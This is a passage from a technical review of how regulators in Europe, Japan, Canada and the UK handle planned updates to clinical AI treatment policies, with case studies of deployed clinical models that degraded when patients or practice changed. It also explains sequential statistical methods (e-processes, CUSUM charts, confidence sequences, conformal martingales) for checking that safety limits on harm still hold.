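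The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI, including AI devices that need such an assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, a form of policy-induced shift in which biased outputs become the data for later learning.

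The exemption works much like a PCCP, but it applies only under the AI Act. Manufacturers must still obtain approval under device law for a change that could affect safety. A planned update to an insulin policy could therefore need a notified body's approval under device law even if it isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising device law to let manufacturers agree a change plan with their notified body in advance. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

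The Act as adopted applies the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can probably plan for the later date, but should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on it. Device law already applies, so treatment policies used on European patients are regulated in the meantime.

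### The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada

Japan was early to allow for planned changes in law. Since 2020, manufacturers have been able to get a plan for future improvements approved, then notify the authorities when they make those improvements instead of applying again. The scheme covers devices in general, so it also suits products whose hardware and software will change together.

Under Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, a manufacturer can include a change plan in its licence application. As in the United States, the plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol and an impact assessment. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without applying to amend the licence.

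The United Kingdom's regulator, the MHRA, agreed five principles for change plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. A plan should stay within defined bounds, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the whole life of the product. These principles don't authorise any change, and the United Kingdom had no legal equivalent of section 515C when they appeared. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter and more detailed duties to collect and report safety data.

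### No required test that the limits still hold

None of these rules requires a particular statistical test to show that a policy still meets its safety limits after the policy or its patients change. FDA asks manufacturers to propose their own tests, sample sizes and pass marks, and its examples use letters for the thresholds, such as a margin of "z%". European law requires manufacturers to look for significant increases in harm but lets them choose the method.

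Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a test that suits insulin would not suit a programme of walking prompts. But the choice of test can determine the result. Suppose a policy is allowed to cause serious hypoglycaemia in at most 4% of patients, and a retrained version causes it in 9 of 300, or 3%.

| Pass mark | Result for 9 of 300 |
|---|---|
| The observed rate is at most 4% | Pass |
| The upper 95% confidence bound is at most 4% | Fail, because the bound is about 5.2% |
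| The rate is not significantly above 4% | Pass |

The last pass mark treats a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Even 17 cases in 300, a rate of 5.7%, would pass, because a true rate of 4% would produce at least that many about one time in ten. With fewer patients, an even higher observed rate could pass, so a manufacturer could make the test easier by collecting less data. By contrast, a smaller study makes the upper-bound test harder to pass. A regulator can insist on the upper bound when it reviews a particular plan, but the published rules don't require it to.

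## How deployed clinical models failed when patients or practice changed

Few hospitals appear to have used a learned treatment policy in routine care, so most documented failures after release involve software that predicts an illness or alerts staff to one. Festor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the AI Clinician, a learned treatment policy, was "not meant to be used as-is in the real world". In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), about 45% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they used it to recommend treatments, but that broad category doesn't single out policies that choose a sequence of doses.

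Treatment policies use the same kinds of data as prediction models, so they can fail for the same reasons, such as when a hospital admits sicker patients, skips a test or records its results in different units. A policy's errors can do more harm because they result in wrong doses, whereas a clinician who receives a false alert still decides what to do. Policy failures are probably also harder to find, because hospitals can't observe how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

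### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's AUROC, the measure of ranking accuracy described earlier, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the stays with an alert, 12% involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

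Much of this gap may come from how sepsis was defined and timed rather than from a change in patients. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its predictions could simply reflect what the doctor already suspected.

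Case mix also affected how well the Epic sepsis model performed. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier studies of the model.

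The first wave of COVID-19 changed the case mix within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

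Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many fairly healthy patients. If that had been the only change, and none of those patients would have triggered an alert, the daily total would have stayed at 953 alerts and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker or whose COVID-19 resembled sepsis in the model's inputs. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts could have led staff to follow a treatment pathway designed for bacterial infections.

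Nurses at the University of Michigan reported the surge in sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pause was fairly safe because clinicians could still look for sepsis themselves. A hospital that paused a dosing policy would need staff ready to take over every dosing decision.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. It outperformed the first version at all four, but the results still differed between sites.

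| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the second version catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row reflects differences in how quickly hospitals obtain a blood count, since the model is unreliable in the first hour without one. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

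### A kidney-injury alert that may have harmed some patients

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to usual care with or without a pop-up alert. The alert used a fixed rule based on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, so it had no learned model that could go out of date. It notified clinicians of the kidney injury and offered a set of low-risk tests, but recommended no specific treatment.

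Overall, the alert made no difference. Among patients in the alert group, 21.3% had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without the alert. The results for deaths within 14 days were very different when the researchers split them by hospital.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
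| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

An independent board reviewed the results four times during the trial, but those analyses didn't separate them by hospital. The combined death rates alone would have given the board no reason to stop the trial.

Nobody knows why the two hospitals differed. Patients' recorded characteristics didn't explain it, and neither did extra fluids, medication or the number of other alerts. The alert may have distracted staff from more important care, or prompted them to act when waiting was better. The difference may also be due to chance, because the comparison is based on 92 deaths and the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, but argue against introducing such alerts and for reconsidering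 existing ones.

Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found that alerts didn't reduce deaths, although kidney injury progressed less often with them. The earlier trial is a reason to check treatment policies for harm separately at each hospital, even when the software is identical.

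### A septic-shock score that Utrecht decided not to use

TREWScore predicts septic shock in intensive care. Its developers built it from Boston records and reported in 2015 that it had an AUROC of 0.83 and typically gave 28 hours' warning. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, examined whether their hospital in Utrecht could use it.

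Patients in Utrecht received mechanical ventilation in 86% of intensive-care stays, compared with 48% in Boston. Records showed sepsis in 14% of stays in Utrecht and 32% in Boston. Differences in recording could explain part of the sepsis gap, because Dutch clinicians assessed patients for sepsis daily, while the Boston figure relied on billing codes. Among patients who developed shock, the median time to onset was 44 hours in Utrecht and 20 hours in Boston.

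The inputs caused more trouble. Of the 54 candidate measurements, 31 were readily available, 7 needed unit conversion, 14 had to be built from other data, and 1 required a search through written notes. The team couldn't reproduce the remaining one because the original paper hadn't defined it clearly. Unit conversion is simple, but mistakes are dangerous because a normal creatinine of 1 mg/dL is about 88 in the units Utrecht used. Dutch doctors could record a patient's other illnesses up to 24 hours after admission, so a score that needed them at admission would have had to run without them.

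The team abandoned the transfer, deciding not to validate the score or prepare it for use, so nobody measured how accurate the score would have been. The emergency-department work on the AI Clinician showed that sepsis treatment policies face similar obstacles when they are moved between settings.

### Slow drift and stable models

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, gets worse. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built several models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), the models' ranking accuracy stayed at roughly 0.75, but they all increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury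 fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* reports less drift in random forests and neural networks than in regressions.

The 2023 article also describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average prediction rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The average prediction therefore went from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. The formula hadn't changed, so the predictions rose because surgeons were operating on patients whose recorded risk factors were worse. A smaller share of patients died, so care had probably improved. A policy that started an aggressive treatment whenever predicted risk passed a fixed threshold would have treated more and more people who didn't need it.

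Other models have held up well. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on later patients up to 2021. Ranking accuracy didn't change significantly from year to year, and alerts didn't surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions.

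Each German model learned from its own hospital's records, which may explain some of the contrast with Epic's first version. The test was also easier than live use. It replayed past records, so the models' warnings could not change anyone's care, and it counted an alert as correct even if sepsis or delirium had already begun. Several of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models. Still, the results show that a clinical model can keep working through a pandemic.

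### When a warning prevents the outcome

A model can look wrong when its warnings help staff prevent the outcome it predicts. In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop septic shock. Without early treatment, 40 of the 100 would develop it, as would 18 of the other 900. Staff then treat every flagged patient early, which prevents three-quarters of the cases in that group, reducing them from 40 to 10.

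| Period | Shock in 100 flagged patients | Shock in 900 others | Share of all cases that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before staff act on warnings | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| While staff act on warnings | 10 | 18 | 36% |

The hospital has 30 fewer cases, but the model appears to have deteriorated. It predicts a 40% risk of shock for patients who now develop it only 10% of the time, and it seems to miss most cases.

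Suppose the developers retrain the model on these records without including early treatment as a variable. The new model predicts a 10% risk for such patients. If the alert threshold is 20%, it stops flagging them, staff stop treating them early, and 40 in 100 again develop shock. Including the treatment helps only if some similar patients went without it. If staff treated all 100, the records contain no evidence of what happens without treatment.

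A dosing policy could fail in the same way. If a shield forecasts low glucose and the patient eats a snack that nobody records, glucose stays in range. A predictor retrained on that record would learn that the original insulin dose was safe.

The cases above don't show this happening through retraining. However, *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model used in patients with suspected heart attacks, warns that using a model can change both the mix of patients and the link between its inputs and the outcome. Monitoring methods that account for treatment effects can help distinguish a failing model from one whose warnings led to successful treatment.

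Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert could prompt staff to do both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new version was introduced, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

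### How often models degrade and hospitals check

Nobody appears to have counted what share of deployed clinical models get worse. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compares outside tests with the developer's own figures, which does not show whether a model got worse after deployment. The gap between the two differed greatly among Epic's models. Its first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, well below the reported range, while its model for unplanned readmissions had 0.70 against a reported 0.73.

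In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it, and 58% reported doing this for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they didn't know. A hospital could answer yes after a single review, so the figures don't show how many hospitals would notice a change in time to act. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded.

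According to a Healthcare Dive report on an analysis of the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals had tested models on their own data for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that belonged to a health system were more likely to run these tests.

Makers often leave monitoring after release to hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for such surveillance, and describes existing monitoring as "often manual, sporadic, and reactive".

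## Monitoring whether the limits still hold

A hospital that reviews its insulin policy once a year could exceed its safety limit for months before anyone notices. Staff can find the problem sooner by monitoring continuously, if they record the right data and use a test that stays reliable however often they check the results.

### What to record

Zhao recommends monitoring the policy's actions, outcomes by subgroup, uncertainty, overrides and changes in data quality. For insulin and sepsis policies, that could mean keeping the following records, each marked with the patient's group and the policy version.

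| Record | When it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing values, units and how staff took each measurement | At once | A new mix of patients or faulty data |
| Recommended dose | At once | A change in what the policy advises |
| Dose given, and when | Minutes to hours | A gap between advice and treatment |
| Overrides and doses blocked by a shield | Minutes to hours | Doubtful advice, or a change in clinicians' trust |
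| Low glucose | Minutes with a sensor, hours with finger-prick tests | A broken limit |
| Death or lasting disability | Weeks to months | Harm that early measurements miss |

The way harm is measured can change its recorded rate. If a ward replaces four finger-prick tests a day with continuous glucose sensors, staff will find night-time lows that they used to miss, and the policy may appear to have become more dangerous.

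### Changed inputs and broken limits

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has worsened. In the earlier hospital example, if group B's share rose from 10% to 15% of patient-days, the inputs would look different, but low glucose would occur on 3.5% of patient-days, still within the 4% limit. A response shift can break the limit while the inputs still look normal, for example when patients stop taking steroids that were missing from their records.

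Monitoring many inputs produces many false alerts. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 inputs to a classifier and found sporadic alerts before any drift began. These alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift that followed.

Inputs are still worth monitoring because they are available before outcomes. In the hospital example, group B's growing share would alert staff to a broken limit before they had counted any new lows.

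### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Each extra look at the data with an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm, as with interim checks in a trial. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports simulated trials with 20 looks at the data, in which uncorrected methods meant to give 2.5% false positives gave 13% to 15%. A hospital that ran such a test every day would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually, even if its true rate stayed at exactly 4%.

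### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rate of 5% when its limit is 4%. Each patient-day contributes a factor, which is the probability of that day's result at a rate of 5% divided by its probability at 4%. A day with low glucose contributes $0.05/0.04 = 1.25$, and a day without it contributes $0.95/0.96 \approx 0.99$. After $n$ patient-days, $k$ of them with low glucose, the evidence is

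$$E_n = 1.25^{\,k} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.96}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops when this product crosses an upper or a lower boundary. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a true rate of 5%, the boundaries are about 18 and 0.105. If the true rate is 3%, the product usually reaches the lower boundary after about 650 patient-days, and the test ends in the policy's favour. The test suits a single decision, such as whether to release a retrained version, but it provides no monitoring afterwards.

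An e-process can run indefinitely. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value, at any time the hospital chooses to stop, is at most 1 if the limit holds. The product above qualifies, because at a rate of exactly 4% the average factor is

$$0.04 \times 1.25 + 0.96 \times \frac{0.95}{0.96} = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,$$

and at lower rates it is less than 1. Sokolova and Sokolov compare the product to a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one unit and bets against the limit each day, at odds that give no advantage while the limit holds. A theorem called Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, whether staff check the total daily or once a year.

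How long a true alarm takes depends on the average growth of the logarithm of the evidence. At a true rate of 5%, each patient-day adds on average

$$0.05 \ln 1.25 + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.96} = 0.01116 - 0.00995 = 0.00121.$$

The alarm sounds when the total reaches $\ln 20 = 3.00$, so the expected wait is about $3.00/0.00121$, or 2,500 patient-days. On a ward with 50 patients, that is seven weeks, during which about 124 patient-days would include low glucose. Half of all alarms would come within about 1,800 patient-days, but one in ten would take more than 5,000.

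Testing group B alone is much faster. For a suspected rate of 12% against the same 4% limit, a day with low glucose contributes $0.12/0.04 = 3$ and any other day contributes $0.88/0.96 \approx 0.917$. The average growth is

$$0.12 \ln 3 + 0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{0.96} = 0.1318 - 0.0766 = 0.0553,$$

so the expected wait is $3.00/0.0553$, or roughly 54 of group B's patient-days. Six or seven of them would include low glucose. If group B makes up 30% of the ward, that many patient-days accumulate in less than four days. The test would also have raised an alarm under the original mix of patients, when the hospital still met its overall limit.

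The factors work best if the suspected rate is about right. With the factors for 12%, evidence grows on average only if the true rate exceeds about 7.3%, so a group with a rate of 6% would probably never trigger an alarm. The hospital can hedge by running both versions on the group and averaging them. If one version stays near zero, the other must reach 40 before the average reaches 20. At a true rate of 12%, averaging lengthens the wait for an alarm from 54 patient-days to about 67.

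Allowing looks at any time can also reduce the chance of detecting a real benefit. In the simulated trials, which compared two treatments, a conventional design with 20 planned looks detected a real benefit 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the e-process. The e-process did better under continuous monitoring, which is closer to a hospital's situation.

### Shifts that come late

A policy usually works well for some time before anything changes, and an e-process loses evidence during that period. At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the evidence falls by an average of 0.0035 per patient-day. After 1,000 safe patient-days, the evidence has typically shrunk from 1 to 0.03. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about 5,300 patient-days instead of 2,500, because the evidence must first climb back to 1.

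A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. If $x_t$ is the factor from patient-day $t$, the chart follows

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln x_t\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen line. With the line at 3, it would detect a jump to 5% after roughly 1,700 patient-days on average, however long the policy had been safe.

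A CUSUM chart gives a weaker guarantee because it will eventually raise a false alarm, but designers can control the average time until it does. At a true rate of exactly 4%, a line at 3 gives a false alarm about once every 15,000 patient-days, or ten months on the 50-patient ward. At 3%, false alarms would be extremely rare. Raising the line to 5 increases the average interval at 4% to about 140,000 patient-days but delays detection to about 3,300 patient-days. A hospital that can investigate one false alarm a year may reasonably prefer the line at 3 for its faster detection.

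### Watching many groups

If a hospital runs a separate e-process for each of ten groups, with every alarm set at 20, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. Setting each alarm at 200 brings that chance back to at most 5%. Because the evidence multiplies, this tenfold increase less than doubles the expected wait for group B, from 54 patient-days to $\ln 200/0.0553$, or about 96. With a hundred groups and alarms at 2,000, the wait would be about 138.

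Small groups take far longer to provide enough data. If a group makes up 1% of patients, collecting 138 patient-days from it requires 13,800 patient-days across the whole ward, which takes nine months with 50 patients.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that analysts can average e-values without correcting for multiple testing, even if the e-values depend on one another. If ten groups each contribute some evidence, the average can raise an alarm before any single group reaches 200. If only group B has a problem, however, its e-value must still reach about 200 to bring the average to 20. An alarm from the average also doesn't show which group is responsible.

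### Repeated days from one patient

The e-process requires the chance of low glucose on the next patient-day to be at most 4%, given everything seen so far. One unusually sensitive patient can violate this condition even if the average rate is within the limit, because a patient who had a low yesterday is more likely to have one today. Three lows in five days from one patient would multiply group B's evidence by $3^3 \times 0.917^2 = 22.7$, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

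That patient needs attention, but the result provides little information about other patients. The hospital could instead count each patient once, by averaging the five daily factors and multiplying the evidence by that average, 2.17, when the patient leaves. Alarms would then take longer, and the test would measure the average rate per patient rather than per patient-day.

### Outcomes that arrive late

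Low glucose appears within hours, but a sepsis policy may have a limit on deaths within 90 days. Harm can then continue for months before it triggers an alarm, as in adaptive trials. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a detector based on a classifier's precision raised an alarm soon after performance fell if outcomes were available immediately. When outcomes were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

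Delay can also bias the count. A hospital can record a death when it happens, but it can't confirm that a patient survived to day 90 until that day. If it adds each result as it arrives, the first results will all be deaths. It should add every patient at day 90, including those who died earlier, and run a separate test on deaths within a week for faster warning.

Another option is to monitor an earlier sign instead of the final outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the predictions of imaging software. It cautions that the extracted diagnoses may also be wrong. For sepsis, a hospital could monitor whether lactate falls, but only while the relationship between lactate and survival stays the same. If a new drug lowered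 lactate without saving lives, the policy would look safer than it is.

### Harms hidden by overrides

Clinicians can keep patients safe from a policy that is getting worse by rejecting its unsafe doses. Suppose a policy recommends 1,000 doses, clinicians reject 100, and low glucose follows 18 of the 900 they accept. The observed rate is 2%, below a 4% limit, but it leaves out what the rejected doses would have done. If every recommended dose had been given, the rate would have been between 1.8%, if none of the rejected doses caused low glucose, and 11.8%, if all of them did. When experienced staff leave or clinicians become less careful, more of the policy's unsafe doses could reach patients.

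The hospital should therefore monitor both patients' outcomes and the policy's recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to correct the recommendations, whereas research on treatment policies has often treated overrides as clinicians' mistakes. Physicians in the simulated ward described earlier rejected 29% of safe recommendations, so an override does not always mean that the recommendation was wrong. It is not always the clinician's mistake either, and a falling override rate is just as ambiguous.

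Expert review of a random sample of recommendations, including accepted ones, would help show whether the advice is sound. Random selection matters because specialists who review only rejected doses will never find dangerous ones that clinicians accepted. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes audits that are independent of a system's output from those whose probability depends on it.

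### Estimates that stay valid at every look

Off-policy evaluation can in principle estimate the harm from doses that patients did not receive. The usual confidence interval, however, has the same weakness as an ordinary test, because it is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that satisfies

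$$\mathbb{P}\big(L_t \le v(\pi) \le U_t \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $v(\pi)$ is the policy's value and $L_t$ and $U_t$ are the bounds after $t$ observations. Staff could stop using a policy as soon as the lower bound on its harm rate exceeded the limit.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds such sequences from bets. For the insulin limit, a bet of this type multiplies the evidence by

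$$1 + \lambda\,(w_t h_t - 0.04),$$

where $h_t$ is 1 if low glucose followed and 0 otherwise, $w_t$ is the importance weight described earlier, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If every patient receives the policy's dose, $w_t$ is 1, and $\lambda = 0.26$ gives the factors of 1.25 and 0.99 from before.

Suppose instead that a trial gives the policy's dose to a random half of patients. Those patients have a weight of 2 and the others 0. With the best choice of $\lambda$, detecting a rate of 5% takes about 5,000 patient-days, twice as many as before. If only one patient in ten receives the policy's dose, detection takes about 26,000.

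*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses these methods to compare several policies while data are still arriving. It uses doubly robust estimates to calculate the lower and upper bounds separately, and it truncates extreme values.

The main obstacle in hospitals is calculating the weight. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) notes that these confidence sequences assume a known behaviour policy, so they don't apply to ordinary observational records. An app that randomises walking prompts sends each one with a known probability, but nobody knows the probability that a particular doctor would reject a particular dose. Like a standard contextual bandit, the methods also ignore a dose's effect on later decisions. No hospital appears to have used them to monitor a dosing policy.

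### Conformal martingales

A hospital may want to detect a change in patients' responses before the harm rate is clear. A conformal test martingale can do this by comparing each new observation with a reference set. For example, the software could score each glucose forecast by the size of its error. If 5 of 99 reference errors are larger than today's, today's conformal p-value is about 0.05. While nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so betting that they will be small yields no profit on average. One simple bet multiplies the evidence for a change by $1 + (0.5 - p)$, which is 1.45 for a p-value of 0.05. As with an e-process, if the software raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

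An ordinary conformal martingale also raises alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to reference cases that resemble current ones, so the monitor adapts to a moderate change in case mix. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If only this second martingale raises an alarm, the system treats the change as harmless. If both do, the new patients are probably too different from the reference cases for the weighting to correct for the difference. If only the weighted martingale does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as in a response shift.

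They tested this on a US survey of medical spending, bicycle hire records, superconductor measurements and standard image collections, but did not monitor live patients. In the survey data, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms after a mild change in the population, while the weighted one did not. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted martingale detected it after about 116 observations, compared with about 537 for a sequential test of how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true outcome.

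Adapting to case mix is risky if the limit applies to the whole hospital. When group B's share rises, the forecasts may stay just as accurate for each patient, so the weighted martingale could adapt and raise no alarm while the overall rate of low glucose passed its limit. Forecast errors can also grow in a harmless direction. A conformal monitor therefore can't replace a direct count of harms.

Conformal martingales also react slowly to late shifts, for the reason described earlier. Some versions also keep adding new observations to the reference set, so the changed patients gradually look normal after a shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the reference set fixed and divide the gambler's starting money among bets that begin at different times, so a bet that begins just after the shift has no earlier losses.

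The same idea works for the insulin limit. Suppose the hospital starts a new bet each week and gives the bet for week $k$ a share of $1/(k(k+1))$ of the starting money, so the shares add up to 1. If the rate rises to 5% at the start of week 50, that week's bet holds $1/2550$ of the money and must grow 51,000-fold, which takes about 9,000 patient-days. A single bet placed in week 1 would need more than 50,000 patient-days because it would first have to recover from 49 weeks of losses.

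In tests on synthetic data and deliberately corrupted images, Liu and colleagues detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. They also prove that any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm takes longer to detect a shift the later it comes, although the delay need grow only with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

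A small fixed reference set describes normal patients imprecisely, so the test needs a margin for error. With 1,000 reference cases and one standard choice of margin, the average p-value must move more than about 0.04 away from 0.5 before evidence of a change can grow steadily. A slight but lasting change could therefore go undetected indefinitely.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show that the false-alarm guarantee can fail badly on real data. They attached a conformal martingale to software that kept correcting forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar quantities. At a 5% false-alarm level, about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have produced an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes in the data, but the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. On independent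 artificial scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

The monitor's guarantee holds only if the order of the observations carries no information. Errors from software that keeps adjusting itself do not meet this condition, and neither do glucose readings taken every five minutes from the same patient. Before relying on such a monitor, a hospital should run it on records from a period when the policy was known to be stable and count the alarms.

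### When the policy changes its own evidence

Staff can check a limit on harm to patients treated under the policy by counting the harms. They don't need to know what would have happened without the policy. Policy-induced shift makes it harder to explain why the rate of harm has changed, or to tell whether a forecast is still accurate after clinicians have acted on it.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in models that predict outcomes under standard care. Its CUSUM method monitors only patients who received standard care and compares outcomes at the same level of predicted risk. The method works if treatment decisions depend only on recorded information, or if any bias from unrecorded information stays constant over time.

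When clinicians trust a model, its deterioration can take longer to detect. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few of these patients in the monitored group. The model deteriorated most for these patients, so detection took much longer. Retraining also delayed alarms, by a median of 80 patients after a large shift, because each update partly corrected the model before there was enough evidence on the monitoring chart to trigger an alarm.

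The study then replayed 2,434 surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. A locked model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. Changes in anti-nausea treatment, in the patients having surgery and in their general health could all have contributed. No clinician received an alarm during care, and the method assumes that outcomes are known immediately.

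*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six monitoring designs in simulations of a model that predicts hospital readmission. A chart that ignored the model's effect on treatment was the fastest to detect a problem when the whole population changed, but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the designs that corrected for this effect, the most powerful checked whether predictions had become overconfident in any subgroup.

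Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected a treatment that clinicians rarely chose, because more patients then received it, but slowed detection when the change affected the usual treatment.

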